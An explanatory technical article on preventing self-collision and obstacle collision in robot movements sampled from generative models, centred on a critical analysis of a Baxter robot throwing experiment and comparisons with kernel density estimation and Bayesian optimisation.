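# Keeping learned robot movements free of collisions: generators trained on valid motions, and the checks they still need

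## Self-collision and how robots generate movements

Self-collision is unwanted contact between two parts of the same robot, such as a gripper hitting the robot's base or one arm of a humanoid hitting the other. Engineers usually prevent it, along with collisions with nearby furniture and people, by planning every movement with software that contains a geometric model of the robot. A newer approach trains a neural network on recorded movements and then samples new ones from it. In *Behavioral Repertoire via Generative Adversarial Policy Networks* (Jegorova, Doncieux and Hospedales, 2020), for example, a robot sampled throws from such a network until one got the ball past an obstacle. Even if all the recorded movements are safe, the new ones may not be, in which case the robot needs another safeguard.

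### Joint space

An arm's joint angles at any moment fix the position of every point on the arm. Roboticists call the list of these angles a configuration, and the space of all such lists joint space. The more common name, configuration space, also covers sliding joints and mobile bases. Joint space has as many dimensions as the robot has independent joints, or degrees of freedom. It is useful because it represents a robot of any shape as a single point, as Kavraki and LaValle explain in *Motion Planning*. A movement is then the curve that point traces.

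A flat arm with two links is enough to show what this does to obstacles. Let each link be one metre long, with the shoulder fixed at the origin. Call the direction of the first link θ₁ and the bend at the elbow θ₂. The tip of the arm then sits at

x = cos θ₁ + cos(θ₁ + θ₂)
y = sin θ₁ + sin(θ₁ + θ₂)

Both angles return to their starting values after a full turn, so joint space here is a square whose opposite edges join up, like the surface of a doughnut. If there is a straight wall at x = 1.5 m, the arm goes through it exactly when its tip does, because the elbow never gets further out than 1 m. This happens when cos θ₁ + cos(θ₁ + θ₂) exceeds 1.5. Plotted on the square, the poses that the straight wall rules out form a closed, slanted oval around the pose with the arm straight out. The oval reaches 60° to either side in θ₁ and about 83° in θ₂.

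Smaller obstacles produce odder shapes in joint space. Maciejewski and Fox (1993), in *Path Planning and the Topology of Configuration Space*, showed that for this kind of arm a single point in the room becomes a curve, because the second link can touch the point anywhere along its length. For a point just beyond the first link's reach, the curve looks like an inverted S. A point close enough for the first link to hit also adds a straight line, because the elbow angle doesn't affect whether the first link touches it. Two obstacles that are well apart in the room can merge in joint space if the arm can touch both at once. Oriolo's *Configuration Space* adds that the free region can split into separate pieces, leaving no collision-free path between some collision-free poses.

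Nobody computes this map exactly for a real arm. The textbook chapter *Path and Trajectory Planning* approximates it for a two-link arm by laying a grid over joint space and testing every cell with a collision checker. This program takes a configuration and the geometry of the robot and scene, and returns whether anything touches. With one-degree cells, the grid requires 129,600 tests. A seven-joint arm at the same resolution would require about 8 × 10¹⁷, so practical methods test only the configurations they need.

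### The robot against itself and against the room

*Obstacle region for multiple bodies* (LaValle, 2020) formally defines collision for a robot with several links. A configuration is in collision if any link overlaps an obstacle, or if two links from a chosen list of pairs overlap. The list usually excludes neighbouring links, because the joint between them keeps them in permanent contact. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of links, though engineers can often remove pairs that can never touch.

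The two halves of that definition depend on different information. Suppose the gripper at the tip of the two-link arm has to stay 20 cm away from the shoulder mount. The distance between them is 2|cos(θ₂/2)| metres, so the forbidden poses are those in which the elbow is within about 11.5° of folding completely shut. The distance doesn't depend on θ₁, because turning the shoulder swings the whole arm round without changing the distance between its parts. The forbidden strip is therefore the same whatever the room contains, and an engineer can map it once for a given robot or train a function to approximate it. The oval for the wall, by contrast, shifts whenever somebody moves the wall, and if the obstacle is a person, the forbidden region shifts constantly.

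*Learning Safe Flow-Matching Robot Policies from Binary Feasibility Oracles* (Ma, Jin and colleagues, 2026) makes this dependence explicit by writing the allowed region as C(ξ), the set of all configurations q that pass a yes/no test in context ξ, meaning the task and the scene. For pure self-collision, one can drop the ξ unless the gripper is holding an object. This exception matters a good deal in practice, because a held object moves with the arm and can hit things the bare arm would miss. Ma and colleagues therefore attach the geometry of the carried bottle to the gripper once the robot has grasped it.

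Enough examples from one robot can in principle teach a network all of that robot's self-collisions, but no dataset covers every room. Acar and Tee (2022), in *Approximating Constraint Manifolds Using Generative Models for Sampling-Based Constrained Motion Planning*, therefore kept obstacles out of their trained models. The same model can then be used in new surroundings, where a conventional planner avoids the obstacles. Policies that learn directly from demonstrations do not separate the two tasks in this way. According to *Constraining Streaming Flow Models for Adapting Learned Robot Trajectory Distributions* (2026), they often collide in unfamiliar environments because training encodes geometry only weakly. Such environments are out of distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data, and a model's output there is unreliable.

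### Thick regions, thin surfaces and the word "manifold"

A generator is a trained model that turns random noise, and often a goal such as a target position, into a single pose, a whole path, or a controller. A controller, also called a policy, is the rule or list of parameters that determines how the robot moves. The hope is that the generator's output stays inside the admissible set, which contains all the movements that satisfy the stated limits.

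The difficulty depends on the type of limit. "Stay on this side of the wall" is an inequality, and it leaves a region with volume. In the two-link example, the wall rules out about 8.5 per cent of joint space, so more than nine in ten randomly chosen pairs of angles are valid. Rejection sampling, which means drawing samples and discarding those that fail a test, works well here. Acar and Tee make the same point about collision limits in general, except in narrow corridors, where hardly any random pose fits.

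The requirement "keep the tip at a height of exactly 1 m", however, is an equality. The poses that satisfy it form a curve on the square, and because a curve has no area, the chance that a random pose lands on it is zero. Even with an allowed error of 1 cm either way, only about one random pose in 230 passes. A humanoid that has to keep both feet planted must satisfy several such equations at once, which makes rejection sampling hopeless.

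The usual remedy is projection, which moves a sample to a nearby point that satisfies the constraints. Kingston, Moll and Kavraki (2018) describe the standard procedure in *Sampling-Based Methods for Motion Planning with Constraints*. It expresses the constraint as a function F(q) that equals zero when the joint angles q satisfy it. Each step computes F at the current angles, uses the derivatives of F to estimate the change in angles that would bring it to zero, and applies that change. The steps are then repeated. If the two-link arm starts with both angles at 30°, its tip is at 1.37 m. One correction brings it to 0.95 m, and a second brings it within a millimetre of the target.

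Kingston and colleagues use "constraint manifold" in the strict sense, for the set of solutions of F(q) = 0. With n joints and k independent equations, it has n − k dimensions and usually no volume. Other authors use "manifold" more broadly. Lembono, Pignat and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Constrained Distributions of Robot Configurations with Generative Adversarial Network*, also apply it to the region that obstacle avoidance leaves available, a "manifold with non-zero volume". Jegorova and colleagues describe a "complicated manifold" of reasonable policies in a space of controller parameters, for which nobody has written down an equation. LaValle (2020), in *Defining the Configuration Space*, writes that the whole configuration space is usually a manifold.

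The wide usage is mathematically correct, since an open region of a manifold is itself a manifold of full dimension, but it wrongly suggests a thin surface. For collisions, the admissible set is mostly a thick region with an irregular boundary. Small generator errors are harmless deep inside this region but cause contact near its edge. On a thin surface, nearly every sample would miss slightly and need projection. A generator also has a "learned manifold", the region of movement space where its samples land. It approximates the admissible set, but it can extend past that set's boundary or miss large parts of the set.

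### Three kinds of generator

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator G turns a vector of random noise z into a sample G(z), here a pose or a controller. The discriminator D receives recorded and generated examples and outputs the probability that each one is recorded. Training adjusts D to tell the two apart and G to produce samples that D classifies as recorded. After training, engineers can discard D, and each new draw of noise gives a new sample in a single pass through G. A common fault is mode collapse, in which G produces only a few of the possible types of solution.

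When a diffusion model is trained, a fixed procedure gradually adds random noise to recorded movements until nothing recognisable remains, and a network learns to remove the noise. To generate a movement, the robot's computer starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, removing some of the noise each time. This repetition takes computing time, which *UniConFlow* (2025) lists as a drawback of the method, but it also lets an engineer intervene at many points before the movement is finished.

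Flow matching also turns noise into data, along paths defined by a differential equation. Ma and colleagues use a version with a fixed number of steps, T. A straight line connects a random starting sample X₀ to a recorded movement A. After k steps along this line, the sample is X_k = (1 − k/T)X₀ + (k/T)A, and the network learns to predict the next step, (A − X₀)/T, from X_k and the robot's current observation. To generate a movement, the program starts from fresh noise, then predicts and adds a step T times.

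### Where a collision can be prevented

None of these three training objectives, in its basic form, contains a term for contact. The flow-matching loss, for example, is the squared distance between the predicted and correct step, so it penalises a one-centimetre error towards an obstacle as much as one away from it. Protection against collisions has to come from elsewhere, and can be added as early as the training data. Ma and colleagues planned their demonstrations around obstacles enlarged by 4 cm and kept only successful episodes that passed a safety check. Collision-free data alone is not enough, because a network that blends a path to the left of a post with a path to the right of it may produce one that runs straight into the post.

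Engineers can also change the training loss to penalize constraint violations. Lembono and colleagues add penalties for exceeding joint limits and for losing balance. *ConFlow* (2026) trains constraints into the flow, so that ordinary sampling needs little or no correction afterwards. But training relies on gradients, and a collision checker that returns only yes or no doesn't provide them. Ma and colleagues note that these methods typically require an explicit or differentiable description of the constraint, which may not exist for a robot arm among obstacles.

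During sampling, guidance can push a half-finished movement towards lower collision cost. *ConFlow* offers this as an option. At each step, the program adds λ∇C to the learned velocity, where C depends on the smallest distance between the robot and the obstacle and λ sets the strength of the push. Half-finished samples can pass through a table without physical harm because only the final movement is sent to the motors. However, guidance does not guarantee that the final movement is free of collisions. If λ is too small, contact remains, and if it is too large, it pulls the movement away from anything the network has learned. Ma and colleagues raise a related objection to all corrections added after training, which is that the policy learned without them.

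A collision checker can examine a completed movement plan before the robot moves. Jegorova and colleagues checked all their throwing plans for self-collision in this way and called it common safety practice. The check can still miss collisions because, as Kavraki and LaValle explain, programs usually test a path only at closely spaced points. With the two-link arm stretched out, a one-degree turn of the shoulder moves the tip 3.5 cm, so a thin obstacle could fit between two tested points. To check for self-collision, the program needs only the robot's own geometry, which the manufacturer can supply. To check for other collisions, it also needs an up-to-date model of the scene, and the result is valid only until the scene changes.

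Only protection that acts while the robot is moving can respond to a person who steps in after the check. In *Integrating Flow Matching and Model Predictive Control for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026), a flow-matching model proposes a path and a separate controller follows it, leaving it temporarily if necessary to avoid a collision. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) proposes path-consistent filtering for diffusion policies, in which the robot brakes while staying on its intended path. Because braking takes time and distance, such a filter has to account for where the person could be by the time the arm stops.

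## The Baxter experiment: sampling throws from a trained network

Jegorova and colleagues used only two of these safeguards when they taught a robot to throw. They trained their network on throws from a search that discards self-colliding ones, and they checked every new throw before the robot made it. Neither the training loss nor the sampling procedure accounted for contact, so the experiment is a fairly clean test of how many self-collisions a network avoids just by imitating valid movements.

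The experiment used a Baxter, a research robot with two seven-jointed arms, which threw with its right arm. The network was given a point on the floor and had to produce throws that would land there, with a different throw each time it was sampled. Jegorova and colleagues call it a generative policy network because each sample is a complete controller, or policy. They wanted variety so that the robot could switch to another throw if an obstacle blocked one or a joint failed.

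### A throw in fifteen numbers

Each controller is a list of 15 numbers: the angles and velocities of the seven joints when the gripper releases the ball, and the time from the start of the movement to the release. The controller is open-loop, so these numbers fix the whole movement in advance and the robot cannot adjust it in response to what it senses.

To turn the list into motion, the control program fits a cubic curve to each joint separately. Suppose a joint starts at angle θ₀ and has to reach angle θ_T with velocity v at the release time T. Write Δ for the difference θ_T − θ₀, and s for t/T, the fraction of the time that has passed. A cubic in s has four coefficients:

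θ = a + bs + cs² + ds³

Four conditions on the throw determine the coefficients a, b, c and d. The joint is at θ₀ when s = 0, so a = θ₀. Every throw begins at rest, so b = 0. At release, when s = 1, the joint has moved by Δ, so c + d = Δ. Because s increases by 1/T every second, the joint's velocity at release is (2c + 3d)/T, which must equal v. Solving the last two equations gives c = 3Δ − vT and d = vT − 2Δ.

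Take a joint that starts at 0 and has to pass 0.2 rad (about 11°) at 2 rad/s after one second. Then c = −1.4 and d = 1.6, and the path is

θ(t) = 1.6t³ − 1.4t²

The negative term dominates at first, so the joint swings backwards. Its velocity, 4.8t² − 2.8t, returns to zero after about 0.58 s, when the joint is at roughly −0.16 rad. The joint gets back to 0 rad only at 0.875 s, then moves from there to the release angle in the last eighth of a second.

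A cubic that starts from rest can reach velocity v without going backwards only if Δ is at least vT/3, which here is 0.67 rad. If Δ is smaller, the joint must first swing back to make room to accelerate. This can break a joint limit even when the start and end positions are within it. Baxter's elbow joint E1 can't go below −0.05 rad, according to specifications published by the World Robot Conference (2021), so it could start at 0 and release at 0.2 rad, but the cubic path between them would take it below its limit.

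A collision checker also has to test poses all along the curve, because a safe launch pose does not prove a safe path. The seven joints may swing back by different amounts at different times, taking the arm through poses unlike those at its start or release. The checker should test the motion after the release too. *From exploration to control* (Kim, Coninx and Doncieux, 2019) uses the same kind of controller and adds a movement after the release to bring the arm smoothly to a stop. The 15 numbers don't describe that movement, yet a joint braking from 2 rad/s at 7 rad/s² turns through almost another 0.3 rad.

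Because the starting pose never changes, the 15 numbers determine everything up to the release. Each possible throw is one point in a 15-dimensional space and either involves a self-collision or doesn't. The network has to learn the shape of the region without self-collisions from examples alone.

### Collecting 15,000 throws

Jegorova and colleagues collected these throws in simulation, without human demonstrations. They used quality-diversity search, an evolutionary method that looks for many different good solutions instead of a single best one. They refer to Kim and colleagues for the details.

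That search begins with random lists of 15 numbers and runs each one in a simulator. It discards any list that makes the arm hit itself or exceed a joint's limits on position, velocity or acceleration. For the rest, it records 11 numbers that give the ball's landing point and the gripper's position at three moments during the throw. A throw joins the repertoire if its 11 numbers differ enough from those of every stored throw. A throw that closely resembles a stored one replaces it only if the new throw needs clearly less torque at the joints. The search then picks the 240 most unusual stored throws as parents, recombines and slightly alters their controllers to make 240 new candidates, and repeats the process with them.

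After 2,000 rounds, or about 480,000 candidates, Kim and colleagues had an average of 14,473 throws over 26 runs. When they replaced the evolutionary step with fresh random lists, they got only 1,085. Jegorova and colleagues trained on a repertoire of similar size to the first, around 15,000 throws.

If the experiment kept the same filter, the training set contains no self-colliding throws, or at least none that the simulator recognised. The network also has no failures to learn from, because the search discards the rejected candidates, which would have shown where the valid region ends, before training starts. The selection does not favour clearance either. A throw in which the gripper passes a millimetre from the robot's body is as valid as one in which it passes 30 cm away, and a search that rewards unusual gripper paths may well collect many such near misses.

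The robot can use the repertoire without a network by looking up the throw whose recorded landing point is closest to the target and repeating it. Jegorova and colleagues used this method as their main baseline. Its weakness is that the 15,000 throws cover the floor well but include few ways of reaching any particular spot. *DREAM Architecture* (Doncieux, Bredeche and colleagues, 2020), an overview of the project behind this work, reports one or a few stored throws per target.

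### The loss and its landing-point term

The generator G takes 100 random numbers, z, and the two floor coordinates of the target, c. It returns a controller and also a prediction of where the ball will land. The discriminator D receives a controller together with a target and estimates the probability that the pair comes from the repertoire. Jegorova and colleagues train the two networks on

min_G max_D  E[log D(π, c)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z, c)_¬T))] + ‖G(z, c)_T − c‖

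Here π is a stored controller, E is an average over many examples, the subscript T marks the predicted landing point, and ¬T marks the rest, which is the controller. The first two terms are the standard GAN objective. D raises them by assigning stored throws a probability near 1 and generated throws a probability near 0, and G lowers the second term by generating throws that are harder to distinguish from stored ones.

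The last term is the distance between the predicted landing point and the target. Jegorova and colleagues found that it helped, but it teaches less physics than one might expect because the loss doesn't include a simulator. The generator itself predicts the landing point, and since the target is one of its inputs, it could reduce this term by copying the target. The generator must therefore learn to match controllers to targets largely through D, which evaluates the two together.

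Training took 1,000 passes through the data (epochs), with 20 updates of G for every update of D. Jegorova and colleagues tried noise vectors of 7 to 200 random numbers, and a length of 100 gave the most varied throws while keeping errors and self-collisions among the lowest. Seven random numbers can't cover all the throws to a given target, because a throw has 15 free numbers and fixing the landing point removes only two, leaving 13 dimensions of variation.

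### Accuracy against variety

The basic test used 25 targets in a 5 × 5 grid on the floor around the robot. The network produced ten throws for each target in simulation, and the real Baxter then made three throws at each, except where the laboratory walls blocked them. For each target, Jegorova and colleagues measured accuracy as 1 minus the root-mean-square landing error, and diversity as the spread of the ball's paths through the air.

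The repertoire was slightly more accurate, as expected, because it replays throws whose landing points are already recorded. The network's throws were much more varied, and its results on the real robot were comparable to those in simulation. Jegorova and colleagues combined accuracy and diversity into a single score using the harmonic mean, and the network scored significantly higher (p < 3 × 10⁻¹²).

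The result depends heavily on the choice of score. The harmonic mean of accuracy and diversity stays close to the smaller of the two, so an accuracy of 0.9 with a diversity of 0.05 gives about 0.09, whereas 0.8 with 0.3 gives 0.44. A method that repeats one stored throw has almost no diversity and will score badly however well it aims. The result confirms that the network finds many ways of hitting a target, as its designers wanted, but not that it throws better when one way is enough.

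### What 98.4 per cent means

Jegorova and colleagues report that 98.4 per cent of the plans the network generated were free of self-collision. They give no count, but the basic test had 250 simulated throws, and 98.4 per cent of 250 is exactly 246. The network had no kinematic model (a description of how long the arm's links are and how the joints connect them), so anything it learned about self-collision came from the training throws. The researchers conclude that it had learned something about which controllers are reasonable, as well as which ones hit a target.

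Whether that rate is good enough depends on whether the other 1.6 per cent of throws are caught before the robot performs them. If each throw independently has a 1.6 per cent chance of self-collision, n unchecked throws all stay clear with probability 0.984ⁿ. The chance of at least one self-collision is then about 15 per cent in ten throws, 50 per cent in 43 and 80 per cent in a hundred. A robot that threw once a minute without checks would hit itself about once an hour.

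Using a checker with the same network requires little extra sampling. The checker discards about one draw in sixty and the program draws again, so it needs 1.016 draws on average for each throw it keeps. Jegorova and colleagues ran the checker throughout, so the 98.4 per cent is the share of draws that passed the check, not the rate at which the real arm avoided collisions.

The independence assumption may not hold across targets, because the collision rate may differ between them, even though fresh noise makes the draws for any one target independent. Suppose the count was 4 in 250 and all four self-collisions came from ten throws at the same awkward target. The rate there would be 40 per cent, and another ten unchecked throws at that target would almost certainly include a self-collision, while throws at other targets would be fine. Even if the rate is the same for every target, four self-collisions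 in 250 throws are compatible with a true rate of about 0.4 to 4 per cent, which puts the risk of at least one in ten throws between about 4 and 34 per cent.

It is also hard to say how much of the 98.4 per cent is due to learning, because Jegorova and colleagues don't report how often an arbitrary list of 15 numbers leads to a self-collision. Their closest comparison is with kernel density estimation and Bayesian optimisation, both of which often produced throws that hit the robot or the obstacle. The network does slightly worse than the repertoire, with 1.6 per cent of its throws failing, partly because new throws haven't passed the search's filter as the stored ones have.

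Jegorova and colleagues compared networks trained for 20, 50, 100 and 1,000 epochs. Performance generally improved with more training, and there were almost no self-collisions once training had gone on long enough, but the difference between 100 and 1,000 epochs was not statistically significant. They also trained networks for 100 epochs each on 1,000, 5,000, 10,000 and 15,000 throws. The largest set gave the best results, but performance fell fairly slowly as the data shrank, and they concluded that large-scale data was not crucial. A thousand throws might be enough if every generated throw will be checked anyway, but neither experiment gives much support for dropping the checks, because some self-collisions remained even after long training.

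The checker tests a model of the robot, which may differ from the real one. To test the effect of a small mismatch, Kim and colleagues added 0.05 rad to two shoulder joints in their simulator and delayed the gripper by 50 milliseconds. About 80 per cent of the stored throws then landed more than 5 cm from where they should have. Although this test measured only aim, an error of 0.05 rad at one joint also moves a gripper a metre away by 5 cm. A throw that clears the robot's body by 3 cm in the model could therefore strike it in reality, so the check needs a margin at least as large as the expected error.

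### Why imitation leaves some collisions in

Part of the explanation is that 15,000 examples are spread thinly over 15 dimensions. A grid with only two values per dimension would have 2¹⁵ = 32,768 points, more than twice the number of examples. Most generated controllers therefore lie in gaps between examples, where the network has to interpolate. This is risky near the edge of the valid region, because the data include no rejected throws to show where that edge is.

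Small changes to a valid movement can sometimes cause a collision. In a second task, Kim and colleagues had Baxter operate a joystick. They offset two shoulder joints in the simulator by 0.01 rad and adjusted stored movements to compensate. Of the 720 movements that needed adjusting, 33 failed because the arm hit the table or the base of the joystick.

The loss offers little reward for removing the last few collisions. Suppose a generator matched the data perfectly except that 1.6 per cent of its samples were self-colliding throws, and the discriminator recognised every one of them. The first two terms of the loss would then exceed their minimum by only about 0.8 per cent of the excess for a generator whose samples never resembled the data. Ordinary fluctuations in training can easily be larger than this difference. The loss also penalises a self-collision no more heavily than any other oddity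 the discriminator can detect, such as a release a little later than any in the repertoire.

Another obstacle is mathematical and would remain even with unlimited data. *Disconnected Manifold Learning for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) builds on the fact that a continuous function turns a connected set of inputs into a connected set of outputs. A GAN's noise normally comes from one connected region. If the valid throws form two separate regions, say one overarm and one underarm, a generator that produces both must also produce some invalid throws in between. Training can make the transition so abrupt that few samples fall within it, but can't remove it. *Learning Disconnected Manifolds* (2020) derives an upper limit on the share of good samples in this situation and recommends rejecting the bad ones after generation. Nobody has mapped Baxter's valid throws to see whether they form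 separate regions, so this may or may not account for any of the 1.6 per cent.

Diffusion and flow-matching models have since replaced GANs in much of robotics, but they don't guarantee valid output either. *Integration Matters* (2026) attributes this, for diffusion models, to training that never directly enforces constraints on the finished sample. *SAD-Flower* (2025) calls the lack of guaranteed constraint satisfaction a critical limitation of generative planners in general.

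*ActSafeGuard* (2026) provides the most direct recent test. It sets position limits at the smallest and largest values in the training data, so every demonstration satisfies them. Two existing robot policies, π0.5 and Fast-WAM, were trained on those demonstrations and tested in similar environments, but they averaged only 51.42 and 22.99 per cent on the paper's safety score. Comparing these scores with the Baxter experiment's 98.4 per cent would be unfair to the newer models, because limits set at the extremes of the data leave no margin, and a policy can break one by overshooting slightly without hitting anything. The result is still relevant to Baxter because it shows that valid training data did not keep the output valid, even in familiar environments.

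### Obstacles and damaged joints

Obstacles are harder for this network to avoid than self-collisions because they can change after training. The generator's only inputs are the noise and the target, so moving a wall in front of the robot doesn't affect the throws it produces. Training on more throws of the same kind wouldn't help. The network can generate varied throws, but a separate check has to select the ones that avoid the obstacles.

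Jegorova and colleagues tested how much varied throws help by blocking randomly chosen patches of the floor, 1 to 8 per cent of its area, in 1,000 simulated layouts. For each target they drew ten throws and counted how many avoided the obstacles and landed within a set distance of the target. With a tolerance of 0.2 m, the network did much better than the repertoire when one hit in ten was enough. When nine hits were required, the repertoire was slightly ahead, but it reached nine for only around 10 per cent of targets. With a tolerance below 0.1 m, neither method succeeded.

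This pattern follows almost automatically from the difference between repeating one throw and trying ten different ones. Suppose an obstacle blocks each way of throwing with probability one half. Ten repeats of a single throw either all get through or all fail, so the chance of at least one hit and the chance of at least nine are both 50 per cent. Ten independent throws give at least one hit 99.9 per cent of the time, but nine or more only about 1 per cent of the time. Variety helps if several failures are acceptable, or if the robot can find out which throws will fail before making them.

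The tests with damaged joints had a similar outcome. Jegorova and colleagues replaced the planned velocity of one joint with random noise and again counted hits out of ten, now at five targets. The network did at least as well as the repertoire in most cases, especially when few hits were required. The network was weaker with damage to joint 1, the one nearest the body, while the repertoire was weaker with damage to joints 2 and 7. When the three joints nearest the gripper failed together, neither method was clearly better.

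A damaged joint makes collisions a more serious problem than these hit counts suggest. A checker tests only the path the arm is supposed to follow. If one joint moves at random, the arm follows a different, unchecked path. A better generator or a stricter check of the plan would not fix this, so the robot would need to detect the fault and stop.

In the physical trial, Jegorova and colleagues placed an obstacle between the real Baxter and a basket. Jegorova, Doncieux and Hospedales (2018) report in *Behavioural Repertoire via Generative Adversarial Policy Networks*, an earlier preprint of the study, that every throw in the repertoire collided with it. The ball had to go over the obstacle or around its left side, which is awkward for a right arm. The researchers sampled ten throws from the network and ran them in the simulator, where three avoided the obstacle and landed in the basket. The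 published photographs show the robot successfully making two of those three throws.

This is good evidence that the network can produce useful throws that its training set lacks, but weaker evidence of how often it does so. Three usable throws out of ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent, and the experiment tested only one obstacle in one position. Ten draws would include at least one usable throw 97 per cent of the time if the true rate were 30 per cent, but only about half the time if it were 7 per cent.

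The trial also raises a problem for one of the arguments for the method. Jegorova and colleagues note that the standard approach to obstacles requires the robot to locate them accurately in three dimensions and plan around them, whereas trying varied throws until one works requires less. But in the trial they found the three good throws by simulating all ten with the obstacle in place, which requires knowing where the obstacle is. Otherwise the robot would have had to try the throws for real, and the simulation predicted that seven of the ten would hit the obstacle or miss the basket. That kind of trial and error is acceptable when a robot throws a light ball past a box, but not when a person is in place of the box.

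## Other ways to draw new throws: density estimation, noise and optimisation

Jegorova and colleagues compared their network with three methods that need less computation to generate new throws from the 15,000 stored ones. Kernel density estimation (KDE) and added noise both alter a stored throw at random, while Bayesian optimisation starts from a stored throw and tries to improve it. Because all three used the same examples as the network, any gap between them and the network gives some idea of how much training contributed to the network's 98.4 per cent.

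### Throws as clouds of probability

KDE needs no training. It places a bell-shaped cloud of probability around each of the n stored throws and adds the clouds together. If πᵢ is the i-th stored throw, the estimated density at a new throw π is

p(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ K_h(π − πᵢ)

where K_h is a normal distribution with standard deviation h in every dimension. The width h is the bandwidth. Since a throw mixes angles, velocities and a time, it makes sense to normalise the data first by dividing each of the 15 numbers by its standard deviation across the repertoire.

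To aim at a target c, the program replaces the equal weights 1/n with weights that shrink as the stored landing point cᵢ gets further from c. It then picks a stored throw at random according to these weights and adds h times a fresh normal random number to each of that throw's 15 entries. Weights that shrink more slowly with distance give the sampler more ways to throw but worse aim. If the landing points were spread evenly over a floor four metres square, only about seven would lie within 5 cm of a given target, compared with about 118 within 20 cm.

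Draws usually land much farther than one bandwidth, h, from their stored examples. The squared distance between a draw and its example is a sum of 15 squares that average h² each, so the typical distance is √15 × h, or about 3.9 bandwidths. Only about one draw in four million lands within one bandwidth of its example in 15 dimensions, compared with 68 per cent in one dimension. Scott's rule, a common default, sets h to n^(−1/(d+4)) standard deviations for n examples in d dimensions, which is 0.60 here. A typical draw would then be 2.3 standard deviations from its example, while the stored throws are typically 3.9 from the average throw.

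The direction of the noise also matters, because a throw's parameters have to change together. The shape of each joint's cubic path depends only on the joint's total movement Δ and the product of its release velocity v and the release time T. Raising all seven release velocities by 10 per cent and dividing the release time by 1.1 therefore gives exactly the same path at a higher speed. If the original throw was free of self-collision up to the release, the faster throw is too.

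Independent noise almost never makes a coordinated change like that. The joint in the earlier example, with Δ = 0.2 rad, v = 2 rad/s and T = 1 s, swings back by 0.16 rad before moving forward. Shifting each number by 0.1 can increase the backswing to 0.27 rad (Δ = 0.1, v = 2.1, T = 1.1) or, if all three shift the other way, reduce it to 0.06 rad. When seven joints change like this at once, the arm can pass through poses that no stored throw includes.

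A very small bandwidth avoids the problem by replaying the library almost exactly, so the new throws collide about as rarely as the stored ones and are hardly more varied. A wide bandwidth produces more varied throws but also more collisions. Whether an intermediate bandwidth is useful depends on how much clearance the stored throws have, and the search that collected them did not select for clearance.

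### Adding noise to stored throws

KDE amounts to a library lookup plus noise, so another of the Baxter experiments is close to a test of different bandwidths. Jegorova and colleagues took the stored throw for each target and added Gaussian noise at six levels, with standard deviations from 0.0001 to 1. Some noise improved the library's combined score for accuracy and diversity, but too much quickly made it inaccurate. They concluded that the noise needs careful tuning, because it can easily push a throw off the manifold of good ones.

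That explanation is plausible, but the score includes only accuracy and diversity, so the test doesn't show how many of the noisy throws hit the robot. The noise levels are also far apart. If they are in radians, 0.001 moves a gripper one metre away by only a millimetre per joint, which hardly makes a different throw. Kim and colleagues' mismatch test suggests that 0.1 is too much, since offsets of 0.05 rad at two joints and a slightly late release spoiled most throws. The best setting may well lie between 0.01 and 0.1, where the experiment tested no values.

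### The wall and the damaged joint

After each trial, Bayesian optimisation updates a statistical model that predicts the score of untried controllers and how uncertain each prediction is. It then tries a controller that has a high predicted score or whose result would improve the model. Jegorova and colleagues started it from the best stored throw for the target and allowed ten trials, to match the ten throws they drew from each of the other methods.

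In the first comparison, Jegorova and colleagues placed a simulated wall at random between Baxter and the target, and averaged the results over four combinations of wall and goal. A method succeeded at a target if at least three of its ten throws landed within 0.2 m of it. The network had the highest success rate but was not the most accurate. KDE and Bayesian optimisation often produced throws that hit the wall or made the robot collide with itself. Jegorova and colleagues attribute KDE's failures to its poor fit to 15-dimensional data, and those of Bayesian optimisation to the small number of trials.

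The chart of these results combines collisions with the wall and collisions with the robot in a single bar. The distinction matters because the network could learn from the data to avoid self-collision, but it has no information about the wall and could avoid hitting it only by luck or because its throws tend to follow higher arcs. The caption attributes the network's low collision rate to the diversity of its throws, but that can't be the whole explanation, since diversity doesn't lower the average share of throws that hit a wall. Four wall positions are also too few to rule out the possibility that their placement happened to favour the network.

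A second comparison counted self-collisions separately. One joint at a time was damaged so that it moved at random, and the network, the library and KDE each made ten throws at several targets. Landing errors were similar for all three, and the network again had the highest success rate, with success now defined as three hits within 0.1 m. KDE had more self-collisions than the other two, though the paper describes its rate as "noticeably" higher in the caption and "slightly" higher in the text. The damage may have obscured the difference, because if the simulator counted collisions in the movement the arm performed, the random joint would have caused some for every method, however good the plan.

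### How fair was the comparison?

Jegorova and colleagues don't report the bandwidth they used for KDE or how they chose it. This is a serious gap, because the bandwidth alone can move KDE's collision rate anywhere from the library's to that of random guessing. The results show that KDE did worse than the network at one unknown bandwidth, but not that it would do worse at the best bandwidth or with noise shaped to the way neighbouring throws vary.

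A collision checker would change the comparison further, because the throws kept from KDE would be as free of self-collision as the network's, at least in the checker's model. If half of KDE's draws were self-colliding, the program would need two draws on average for each one it kept, against 1.016 for the network. The simulator can also reject throws that miss the target or hit the obstacle. Suppose that 5 per cent of KDE's draws and 30 per cent of the network's passed all these tests. To have a 95 per cent chance of at least one usable throw, KDE would need 59 draws and the network nine. The network would therefore save computing time, but this advantage has little to do with safety.

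Bayesian optimisation was even less likely to succeed with only ten trials. Measuring how the score changes in each of 15 directions takes at least 16 trials, one at the starting point and one for each direction, so ten are too few to fit even a linear approximation. Early trials are also meant to explore. Counting their collisions is reasonable if the robot physically performs every trial, but not if the trials run in a simulator and the robot performs only the best one.

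All of this evidence comes from one robot making open-loop throws. KDE also has practical advantages that these experiments did not measure. Every draw comes from an identifiable stored throw, so an engineer can inspect the original, or delete a bad example and see the effect without retraining. Limiting the noise can also guarantee that a throw stays clear of the robot's body, which is much harder to prove for a neural network. If the noise never shifts any of seven joints by more than 0.01 rad, no point on an arm with a reach of one metre can move by more than 7 cm. A stored throw that always clears the body by more than 7 cm plus any movement of the body itself will therefore stay clear with any noise within that limit.

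### Sampling from stored movements without training

Newer work suggests that methods of this kind can do much better than KDE did on Baxter. In *Training-Free Imitation Learning with Closed-Form Diffusion Policies*, Mishra and Manchester (2026) built a diffusion policy without a neural network. For a finite set of demonstrations, an exact formula gives the direction in which to move a noisy sample. The formula is based on a weighted average of the stored actions, with the closest ones weighted most heavily.

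Unmodified, the formula only reproduces stored actions, so Mishra and Manchester smooth it with two adjustable widths. The first, h, acts as a bandwidth for observations. When h is small, the policy copies actions only from situations very similar to the current one. The second, τ, controls how much the policy blends different actions. If τ is too small, the policy memorises, and if it is too large, the policy blurs distinct movements together.

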